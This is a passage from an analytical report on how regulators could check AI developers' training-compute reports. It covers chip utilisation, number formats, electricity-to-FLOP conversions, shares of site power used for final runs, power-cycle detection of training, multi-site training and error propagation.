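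The highest figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied training-data filtering in runs of only about five days each. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller open model. For comparison, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 38–43% for Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 models.

Beam's low figure is partly due to its mixture-of-experts design, which requires chips to send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. MFU fell further, to 13.7% and then 7.7%, when Reflection trained the model on longer texts. These two figures probably exaggerate the drop, because Reflection didn't count the operations that grow with the length of the text.

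The model and the chips aren't enough to predict MFU, because software also has a large effect. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that, in repeated tests of GPT-3 training on the same number of H100s, better software alone raised MFU from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024. MFU also varies by cloud provider. Patel and Nishball had earlier found that one of Google's H100 services achieved an MFU 15–20% below average for mixture-of-experts models.

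The speed of plain matrix multiplication, the task these chips do best, sets a firmer upper limit, and it is below the advertised peak. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured 90% of the peak on an A100 and cites an Nvidia guide that gives 82% for the GH200, which pairs an H100-type chip with a general-purpose processor. Someone calculating a ceiling on compute could use 82% for this hardware, but the published training runs suggest that even 60% is generous.

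### Number format and chip generation

The H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, but switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training less than doubles the actual speed, because moving data does not speed up as much as the arithmetic. In the December 2024 tests, MFU was 54% for 16-bit training and 39.5% for 8-bit training, measured against the doubled peak, so the chips did about 1.5 times as much useful arithmetic per second with 8-bit training.

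Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-3 took 3.63 joules per token with 16-bit numbers and 2.46 with 8-bit, including cooling. Both figures imply about 1,840 watts per chip at the meter, so 8-bit training saves energy because it runs faster at the same power. An analyst who assumed 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit would underestimate compute by about a third.

Newer chips support more number formats. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s, according to SemiAnalysis, and this peak doubles with 8-bit numbers and doubles again with 4-bit numbers. A strict ceiling for a developer that might have trained in 4-bit would therefore be four times the 16-bit ceiling. The format of a released model does not indicate the format used in training. Reflection offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam, but trained it mainly with 16-bit numbers.

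Each generation also does more arithmetic per watt. According to the ratings in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak 16-bit throughput per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 from the A100 to the H100. It rose by a further factor of 1.6 with the B200, which has a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s and is rated at 1,000 watts.

Developers do not automatically get the benefit of a newer chip's higher peak speed. At 21% MFU, each of Beam's chips did about 470 × 10^12 useful operations per second, while each H100 that trained Olmo 3 32B did about 405 × 10^12. Beam's chips have 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100 but did only about 17% more useful work per second. The comparison is not like-for-like, because one model is dense and the other is a mixture-of-experts model.

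### From kilowatt-hours to operations

With these figures, the conversion is:

FLOP per kWh = peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600 ÷ kilowatts per chip

If an H100 server draws 80% of its rated power, each chip accounts for 1.02 kilowatts. (This is a share of power, unlike Smith and colleagues' 80% utilisation, which is a share of time.) At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 72 GWh of IT energy.

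That is 40% more computation per kilowatt-hour than in the earlier Llama 3.1 example, which assumed that servers and network equipment drew their full rated power. The 1.02 kilowatts cover only the server, so adding Epoch AI's 14% for network switches and other shared equipment lowers the yield to 1.2 × 10^18 and raises the energy to about 82 GWh.

For a current chip, Parshall gives a rating of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s. If it also draws 80% of its rating when training, each chip accounts for 1.43 kilowatts:

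| Chip and number format | MFU | FLOP per kWh | IT energy for 10^26 FLOP (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 1.4 × 10^18 | 72 |
| H100, 8-bit | 30% | 2.1 × 10^18 | 48 |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 2.3 × 10^18 | 44 |
| B200, 16-bit | 21% | 1.2 × 10^18 | 84 |
| B200, 8-bit | 30% | 3.4 × 10^18 | 29 |

The 8-bit rows use a lower MFU because MFU dropped with 8-bit training in Patel and Nishball's tests. Even if an outsider knows that a site has B200s, the electricity needed for a given amount of training could vary almost threefold with the number format and the MFU. A B200 at Beam's MFU would do less computation per kilowatt-hour than an H100 at 40% MFU.

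### Predicted and reported figures

Four recent training runs allow a test, because their developers published chip-hours along with either the compute or the numbers needed to calculate it. An outsider would usually not know a run's MFU, so the test assumes 40% for each:

| Training run | Chip-hours (million) | Predicted FLOP | Reported or calculated FLOP | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
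| Apertus 70B, pretraining | 6.0 (GH200) | 8.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.05 (H100) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| EngGPT2, all stages | 0.25 (A100) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2.0 |
| Beam, pretraining | 3.23 (GB300) | 1.05 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 |

The totals for Apertus and EngGPT2 come from their developers. I calculated those for Olmo and Beam with the parameter-based method, using 6 trillion tokens for Olmo, and 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters for Beam.

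All four predictions are too high. Beam's error is the most serious for a regulator, because the prediction puts the pretraining run just over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is about a third of that. The errors matter for the first position because they would make honest developers appear to be under-reporting. A ceiling is less affected, since one calculated at 60% MFU would be above the true figure in every case, though nearly five times too high for Beam.

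The estimates are too high mainly because developers usually quote MFU for periods when training is going well, while chip-hours also include crashes, restarts and slow stretches. At the 1,960 tokens per second per chip given in Olmo's report, its chip-hours would have been enough for 7.4 trillion tokens rather than 6 trillion. Averaged over all chip-hours, useful arithmetic was about 31% of the peak for Olmo, 32% for Apertus, 20% for EngGPT2 and 13% for Beam. The Apertus figure would be lower if its chip-hours included failures and downtime.

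Four runs are a small sample, and none comes from the companies with the largest clusters, which may lose less time. But they suggest that an analyst who multiplies a site's total chip-hours by an MFU of 40% will usually overestimate the compute.

Using each developer's own MFU brings some predictions much closer. For EngGPT2, an MFU of 21% gives 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, within 4% of the reported total. For Beam, 18% MFU over 77% of the time gives 3.6 × 10^24, about 8% too high. Neither is much of a test, because EngGPT2's developers calculated their total from average speed and chip-hours, and Reflection calculated MFU from the same token counts and parameters that give the compute.

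#### Tests against electricity

Of the four, only Olmo has an energy figure based on measured power. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded each chip's power at sub-second intervals and found averages of 620 to 649 watts during pretraining, close to the H100's 700-watt rating. They multiplied the chips' energy use by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to include the rest of the IT equipment, then by a PUE of 1.2 from the data centre's operator. This gave 1,423 MWh for pretraining the 32B model, or 1,186 MWh without cooling and other building loads.

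At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh, that electricity would give about 1.66 × 10^24 FLOP. The actual figure was 1.15 × 10^24, so the conversion is 44% too high. Most of the error arises because MFU over the whole run was lower than assumed. The rest comes from power use. Morrison and colleagues' figures work out at 1.13 kilowatts per chip rather than 1.02, but they include network equipment, which the lower figure leaves out, so the two nearly agree.

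The same conversion appears to work far better for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI initiative. *Apertus* (2025) gives about 5 GWh for pretraining the 70B model, which converts to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper's own figure is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% lower.

The agreement is an accident. The developers estimated the 5 GWh by assuming 560 watts per module, and the total matches 4,096 modules running for 90 days, the time they estimated the run would take in a settled production environment. At 560 watts, the 6 million chip-hours they recorded would use only 3.4 GWh, from which the conversion would give 4.7 × 10^24, 30% too low. Over the full 90 days, useful arithmetic would be about 21% of the peak, roughly half the 40% that the conversion assumes. The 560 watts is also roughly half the conversion's 1.02 kilowatts, so the two differences cancel.

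*Apertus 1.5* (2026) multiplies about 2 million chip-hours of further training by the same 560 watts per chip to estimate energy use of 1.1 GWh. Because this estimate is calculated from the chip-hours, it adds no further evidence about compute.

### Reinforcement learning

These conversions all apply to pretraining, when chips do arithmetic nearly all the time. Reinforcement learning differs in that one group of chips generates attempts at tasks and another trains the model on those attempts.

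During training of the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B, the chips generating text drew around 600 watts each, nearly as much as in pretraining. The training chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for new text to train on and drew only 130 to 220 watts each. Generating text also yields little computation for the power it uses, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token.

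Morrison and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the yield. The training chips processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the generating chips produced the same number, the two groups together performed about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. They used 82 MWh of IT energy, which would give a yield of around 6 × 10^16 FLOP per kWh, about a sixteenth of that in pretraining. The true figure may be higher, because the generating chips may have produced attempts that the training chips never used, and because the count leaves out the extra arithmetic for long texts.

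Reinforcement learning took under a tenth as many chip-hours as pretraining for that model, so it hardly affects the total. For Beam, Reflection used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks of reinforcement learning, more than twice the chip-time of pretraining. For every chip that trained the model, between four and five others generated attempts. If an analyst converted all of Beam's electricity at the pretraining rate, most of the estimate would come from reinforcement learning, when the chips probably did far less arithmetic per kilowatt-hour than in pretraining.

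## How much of a site's electricity went to one training run

Even if a checker converts electricity to operations exactly, the result is the total for everything a site's chips did. To estimate the compute used to train one model, the checker also needs to know what share of the electricity went to that training run. This share can be anything from 0 to 1, a wider range than for any other term in the identity. Several companies may also share one building, and one training run may span several buildings.

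### How developers divide their computing

The best-known estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. From press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. It estimates that the final training runs, meaning those that directly produced released models, cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the R&D spending and 7% of the combined total. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The most expensive final run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI assumes used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

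These figures are rough. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and $2 billion of the R&D total depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years in its accounts. The inference figure probably also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, often in the same data centres.

Better data came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their R&D computing costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6% of those costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo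 models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research costs for those models.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, an investment-research firm, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months and notes that the expense covers more than serving customers. Neither total shows how much went to training. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference. If final runs took the same share of R&D computing as at the other three companies, they accounted for 6–14% of Anthropic's computing costs that year.

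Shares also change over time. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was the newer flagship model, and that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's share for 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to its share now.

Using these percentages to check the same companies' compute reports would be circular. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of each model's training compute. They divided the FLOP by the useful operations a chip does in an hour, then multiplied by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Reversing the calculation would only return the FLOP they started with. The GPT-4.5 estimate relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, so it is not independent of methods a checker might use to measure the site.

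### Money, electricity and operations

Denain and Wu warn that their percentages are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run does, so a dollar spent on them usually buys fewer useful operations.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, a final run takes 10% of a developer's chip-hours. Its chips are busy 90% of the time and average 35% of their peak speed, while the developer's other chips are busy 60% of the time and average 15%. Working servers draw 80% of their rated power and idle ones 20%, as in the earlier examples.

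| Measure | Final run's share |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10% |
| Electricity | 13% |
| Useful operations | 21% |

If a training run uses 10% of a developer's chip-hours and every chip-hour costs the same, the run also takes 10% of spending. But if the run performs 20% of the developer's total operations, an analyst who knew that total and assigned 10% of it to the run would underestimate its training compute by half.

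The EU's threshold also counts more than the final training run. It includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which Denain and Wu treat as separate R&D. The share that counts towards the threshold could therefore be higher than any of these estimates.

### A project with complete logs

The most detailed breakdown comes from a much smaller developer, the French AI laboratory Kyutai. It gave researchers logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that took nine months to develop, along with totals for the language model on which it built Moshi. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used these records to divide the project's GPU-time by use instead of inferring the split from costs.

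The project used about 3 million GPU-hours, of which final training took less than 4%. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. An outsider who attributed all the GPU-hours to the final training run would overestimate that run's GPU-time by a factor of more than 25.

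Moshi is an extreme case, because Kyutai was a new laboratory building a new kind of model. For the language model alone, which followed a more standard design, final training took 15.5%. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare their result with published figures for Olmo and for BLOOM, another open language model. The table adds the estimates for the three companies:

| Developer or project | Final training's share | Share of what |
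|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Under 4% | The project's GPU-time |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | R&D compute spending |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | R&D compute spending |
| Olmo, latest generation | 18% | The project's compute |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | R&D compute spending |
| BLOOM | 31% | Compute on the cluster that did the final training |
| Olmo, earlier generation | About 67% | The project's environmental impact |

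Part of this spread arises because researchers draw the boundary of a project differently. An established laboratory can reuse what it learned from earlier models, and that earlier work is not counted in the new project's total. Even with identical boundaries, a checker would have little basis for choosing one share in advance, because a developer trying something new needs more experiments than one repeating a familiar method.

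In Moshi's logs, too, a run's size does not identify it as the final one. Based on the study's percentages, the main model's final pretraining run took about 5 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year). Runs of more than 5 GPU-years made up 43% of the computing in that phase, so some discarded runs were probably as large as the one that produced the model. Thirteen ablation runs took more than a GPU-year each.

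Kyutai had not recorded the power of individual runs, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed the same average power for all of them. The study therefore cannot show how shares of electricity differ from shares of GPU-time.

### Why a year's electricity cannot separate these uses

The same annual electricity total can result from many different splits between training and other work. Suppose a developer's H100s use 100 GWh of IT energy in a year, and the developer reports that 20 GWh went to training its model, 30 GWh to experiments and 50 GWh to users' requests. The total would be the same if training had really taken 40 GWh and users' requests 30 GWh. At the earlier yield of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh, the extra 20 GWh of training would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold.

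A year is also much longer than most training runs. A run that uses a whole site for three months takes about the same share of the site's annual electricity as one that uses a quarter of the site all year. If a site with a steady load did nothing but train GPT-4.5 for the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumes, the run would account for all of the site's electricity during that period but only about 25–45% of its electricity for the year. OpenAI's company-wide share of 7% would be far too low for that site and too high for a site that only serves users, where the true share is zero.

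Estimates are harder when companies share a building. If SpaceX trained its own models in a building where it also rented capacity to Anthropic or Google, a single electricity meter would not show how much each company used. A checker also cannot assume that a large AI site serves one of the best-known developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

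Hourly meter readings could help date a training run by showing when a large load started and stopped. Separate meters for each hall could isolate a run that had a hall to itself. But hourly readings cannot show whether a steady three-month load was one final run, a series of experiments or a large contract to process documents. To find out, a checker would need either the operator's job records, as in compute accounting, or more frequent readings.

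### Recognising training from its power cycle

In most large training runs, the chips work in step. They do a batch of calculations at high power, exchange the results at lower power, and start again, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Power draw during inference is less regular because servers keep starting and finishing requests.

In their October 2026 study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to detect this cycle using a meter on the whole facility. The cycle drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and a single overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. With moderate drift, a standard fixed-frequency test detected only 23% of the simulated training runs.

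The method tracks the frequency as it changes. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second segments and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each segment. It then searches for the strongest continuous path through the segments, penalising sudden jumps in frequency. Random fluctuations rarely form such a path. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

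Detecting the cycle requires a faster meter than most sites are likely to have, one that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and a utility meter that records every 15 minutes would not show the cycle at all.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, so a site that did no large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's recordings into one test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. An operator can lower the detection rate by trying to conceal training, though concealment can have drawbacks for the operator.

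All the power data in these tests came from a computer model. The training part of the model draws on published measurements of real hardware, but the researchers created the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured data. If the power use of real inference has a stronger rhythm than the model assumes, false alarms would be more common. Measurements closer to the chips have worked on real hardware, but they require access to the servers. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

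A chip's power-management circuit can produce a similar cycle, and so can inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. When Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate classifiers on simulated versions of both, the classifiers labelled them as training at least 97% of the time.

The main limit on attributing electricity to one run is that the method detects training but does not measure how much of it took place. In the standard simulation, the researchers assumed that the main run takes 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The method also cannot distinguish a final run from a failed run or a large ablation, because all of them are training. Kimpson and colleagues say that identifying which run a signal belongs to, and how large it is, would also require the total energy, the weak constraint they examined in their companion study.

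The cycle might be more useful alongside a developer's records. If each cycle is one training step, a checker could count the cycles and compare the total with the steps in the log. In the earlier example, a developer logged 750,000 steps and about 5 million H100-hours. On 10,000 H100s, that run would last about 500 hours, at 2.4 seconds per step. If the meter showed the same cycle for 1,000 hours, the developer would have to explain the other 500. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this use, and it would fail if a step produced more than one rise and fall in power.

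### Adding up several sites

When one run uses several sites, a checker has to apply the identity to each site and add the results:

Training compute = sum over sites of (facility energy × share used for the run ÷ PUE × useful operations per joule)

When a training run uses several sites, each site's share has to be applied to that site's own electricity use. Suppose a run takes 60% of the electricity at a site that uses 100 GWh and 10% at another that uses 50 GWh. The run uses 60 GWh at the first and 5 GWh at the second, or 65 GWh in total. Applying the average share, 35%, to the combined 150 GWh would give 52.5 GWh, about a fifth too low.

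*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from decentralised training, which pools hardware that is more widely scattered. In both cases, developers can reduce the data exchanged between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the results. The copies diverge between exchanges, so some of the computation contributes less to the final model than it would have at a single site.

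Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this loss with an efficiency factor:

Single-site equivalent = operations performed across all sites × efficiency factor

In the cases Rahman modelled, the factor ranged from about 0.15 to 0.8. Matching a single-site run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP across several sites at a factor of 0.8, and 6.7 × 10^25 at 0.15. Adding up the electricity used at every site gives an estimate of the operations performed, which is the larger number. That estimate suits a legal threshold that counts operations, but it would overstate the model's likely capability. A checker must also know which of the two numbers a developer has reported.

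The factors are uncertain. Rahman fitted the most important ones to experiments with up to 16 copies of a model and up to 16 billion parameters per model, then extended them to models and networks many times larger. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman also assumed slow internet connections, so large data centres with fast links between them should lose less.

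An account that covers only large sites could miss a run spread over many small ones, even if it measured the large sites accurately. To address this, Rahman recommends registers of who holds AI chips, along with inspections and whistleblower programmes. Spreading a run out makes it less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and these are harder to keep out of a register that covers most of the world's supply.

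## A worked check of a compute report, with its margin of error

Each term in the hardware-based method has its own error, and an analyst has to combine those errors before deciding whether a developer's report looks wrong. In an invented example, a developer trains a model in a building with an estimated 100 MW of IT power. The analyst knows that the building is full of H100s and has good evidence that the training run used the whole building for about 90 days.

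At 1,450 watts of IT power per chip, the building holds about 69,000 H100s. With 16-bit numbers and an MFU of 40%, the estimate is:

69,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

In a harder version of the case, the developer has two such buildings and the analyst does not know how much of their combined capacity the run used. The best guess is half, so the estimate is still 2.1 × 10^26, but its margin of error is wider.

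### How the errors combine

Large errors are easier to express as factors than as percentages. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training thousands of AI models, gives an error of ±90–150% for the models with the least data, but subtracting 120% from an emissions figure would make it negative. Dividing the figure by a factor keeps it positive. If an IT power of 100 MW has a one-sigma factor of 1.30, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 77 MW (100 ÷ 1.30) and 130 MW (100 × 1.30).

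To combine several factors, the analyst takes the logarithm of each one, which turns the product into a sum. Each logarithm is a standard deviation, and its square is a variance. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

| Input | Central value | One-sigma factor | Logarithm | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW per building | 1.30 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| Power per chip | 1,450 watts | 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
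| Running time | 90 days | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| MFU | 40% | 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| Total if the share is known | | | | 0.131 |
| Share used for the run | Half of two buildings | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Total if the share is unknown | | | | 0.295 |

The standard deviation of the whole estimate is the square root of 0.131, or 0.362. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.595, each way, and converting that back from a logarithm gives a factor of 1.8. The range is therefore 1.2 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the share is unknown, the factor is 2.4 and the range is 8.7 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

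This calculation treats the estimate as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. According to the greenhouse-gas inventory guidelines from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2006), the product of many uncertain quantities tends towards a lognormal distribution. Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that the uncertainty in such cases can be worked out with a desk calculator, without a computer simulation.

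Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one contributes most of the total variance. The unknown share accounts for 56% of it, and the running time for only 3%.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The factor for IT power comes from Epoch AI's published finding that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4. If the errors follow a normal curve on a log scale, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation is a factor of 1.30 (log 1.4 / 1.28 = log 1.30). The other four factors are assumptions.

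The factor of 1.10 for running time relies on the analyst's evidence about dates. An analyst who knew only that leading runs usually take two to four months would need a factor of about 1.23, if that span is a 90% range.

The factor of 1.20 for MFU gives a 90% range of 30–54%. This is narrower than the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues give for language models, and the central value of 40% may be too high. In the four recent runs with published chip-hours, useful arithmetic averaged 13–32% of the peak, including crashes and slow stretches. The IPCC guidelines recommend correcting a known bias before estimating the random error. With an MFU of 31%, the estimate would be 1.6 × 10^26.

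The factor for the share is the most doubtful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that a related quantity, the largest model's share of compute in a given year, varied between 0.10 and 0.46. Its forecasts use values drawn from a wider range, 0.05 to 0.5. Treating that as a 90% range implies a one-sigma factor of 2.0 instead of 1.50, which would widen the final range from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.7.

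The table also leaves out the number format, because it has two possible values rather than a continuous range. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard in 2025, at least publicly, while Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and an MFU of 30%, the same chips would perform 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who cannot determine the format should do the calculation for each one and report both results.

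### Three possible reports

One way to judge a report is to work out the MFU that the run would have needed if every other input were right:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ report | MFU needed | Within the range if the share is known? | Within the range if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 10.6 | 4% | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.06 | 38% | Yes | Yes |
| 10^27 | 0.21 | 189% | No | No |

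A report of 2 × 10^25 would place the model below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Based on the estimate, the chance that the run passed 10^26 is 98% if the share is known and 92% if it is not. If the run had the building to itself, poor efficiency is unlikely to explain the low figure, since even Beam averaged 13% over all its chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's own hardware-based and parameter-based figures as evidence of non-compliance. By that standard, this gap justifies demanding the developer's inputs and job records.

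With two buildings, the report would be accurate if the run had used about 5% of their capacity and the rest had gone to experiments and users' requests. That share is low but not absurd, because final training took under 4% of the GPU-time in the Moshi project. The regulator should therefore ask what share the run used before alleging that the report is false.

The comparison gives no reason to doubt the reported 2 × 10^26, but it does not confirm the figure either. If the developer had used 4 × 10^26 and reported half, the estimate would exceed the report by more than the 90% margin only 61% of the time when the share is known, and 36% of the time when it is not.

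A report of 10^27 FLOP is hard to reconcile with this site. The developer would have had to run all 69,000 chips at 94% of their peak 8-bit speed for 90 days. Even with both buildings, it would have needed 47%, which is above the 39.5% that Patel and Nishball measured for 8-bit training. The developer may have exaggerated, or it may have used newer chips or another site. A regulator should care most about a missing site, because every other check on that developer would then rely on an incomplete list of sites.

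Before making any of these comparisons, the analyst has to check that the report and the estimate count the same operations. The report may also contain an honest error. Treating the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates as a 90% range widens the margins from 1.8 to 1.9 and from 2.4 to 2.5.

### Errors that move together

The variances can simply be added only if the errors are independent, and some of them may not be. An analyst who assumes a site was used for one long, smooth training run, when it was used for a mixture of experiments, restarts and training, would overestimate both the share and the MFU. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors would widen the 90% range from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 2.7.

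Other shared errors cancel out. If a company's power figure and the analyst's figure for power per chip both omit network equipment, both are too low by the same proportion, so the chip count is still right.

Since correlations are hard to measure, the IPCC guidelines suggest calculating two extreme cases, one with independent errors and one with complete positive correlation. With complete correlation, the analyst adds the standard deviations instead of their squares, and the factor rises from 2.4 to 6.0. The true factor is probably much closer to 2.4, because an error in counting cooling fans has no obvious connection with an error in estimating MFU.

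Correlation between errors matters more when a developer uses several sites. For four equal sites with known shares, independent errors would partly cancel and reduce the error factor for the total from 1.8 to about 1.35. The factor would stay at 1.8 if the analyst used the same wrong MFU and the same flawed cooling model at every site. *Hugging Carbon* combines three groups of models with errors of 10%, 55% and 120% by averaging the errors, weighted by each group's emissions, which gives about 40%. This method is cautious because it amounts to assuming that the errors all go in the same direction. Treating the groups as independent would have given about 34%.

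An error that makes the estimates for two years 30% too high does not change the ratio between them. An analyst may therefore be able to check a developer's claim that its compute tripled more reliably than either year's figure, provided the share and the MFU did not change in ways the analyst missed.

### Sources that copy one another

Suppose a newspaper, a database and a consultant all put the building's IT power at 100 MW. If each had measured it independently with a one-sigma factor of 1.30, averaging them would reduce the factor to 1.16, and the range for compute with a known share would shrink from 1.8 to 1.6. If all three took the number from the same press release, they count as one source and the factor is still 1.30.

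The analyst therefore has to trace each figure back to whoever first measured or announced it. Epoch AI, whose databases draw on one another, uses only the independent parts of its chip-ownership data when it works out which chips a site holds. It had six power estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene. If each had an error factor of 1.30 and all six were fully independent, their combined error factor would be 1.11. If they came from only two original sources, it would be 1.20.

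Evidence that repeats another source is most misleading when that source is the report being checked, as when a developer calculates its energy disclosure from its compute figure.

### An estimate adjusted to fit the report

An analyst who has already seen the report can unintentionally choose assumptions that match its figure. In the one-building case, an MFU of 30%, a run of 75 days and 1,600 watts per chip would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An MFU of 50%, a run of 100 days and 1,300 watts per chip would give 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. All six values are defensible, so an analyst could make a report at either end of that range look accurate.

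The IPCC guidelines warn about the same problem in expert judgement, where people tend to start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little. The guidelines recommend collecting judgements through a formal procedure and keeping a written record of them. For a compute report, the simplest safeguard is to fix the inputs and the range in writing before anyone on the team opens the report. If the analyst later learns something that changes an input, they can publish both versions and explain the change.

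### Stacking worst cases

Setting every input to the end of its own 90% range looks more cautious. For the two-building case, this gives a factor of 6.0, the same as assuming the inputs are completely correlated, and a range of 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying several independent inputs, each at, say, its 95th percentile, gives a product well beyond the 95th percentile of the possible results. Here, the true figure has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the top of the stacked range, compared with 1 in 20 for the top of the ordinary 90% range.

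With a range that wide, the report of 10^27 would pass the check. So would a report from a developer that had used 2.1 × 10^26 and reported a fifth of it. Stacking is useful for setting a ceiling or for a stress test like that of Smith and colleagues, but it is a poor way to decide which reports to investigate.

### How far a discrepancy should change a regulator's mind

A discrepancy is evidence of under-reporting only to the extent that it is more likely with a dishonest developer than with an honest one. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that the developer has reported half its true compute, and otherwise believes the report to be accurate. The odds of under-reporting are then 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule updates them:

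New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed discrepancy if the developer halved its figure, divided by its probability if the developer was honest. With lognormal errors, it is:

Likelihood ratio = exp[ln 2 × (ln(estimate ÷ report) − ½ ln 2) ÷ variance]

The variance is the total from the earlier table, which is 0.131 if the share is known and 0.295 if it is not. If the share is known and the estimate is twice the report, the likelihood ratio is 6.3. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 6.3:9, a probability of 41%.

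| Estimate ÷ report | Suspicion if the share is known | Suspicion if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 41% | 20% |
| 3 | 86% | 39% |
| 4 | 97% | 56% |

Even if the regulator knows the share, a developer is therefore still more likely to be honest than not when the estimate is twice the reported figure. The result also depends on how suspicious the regulator was to begin with. An initial suspicion of 1% would rise to only 6% on the same evidence.

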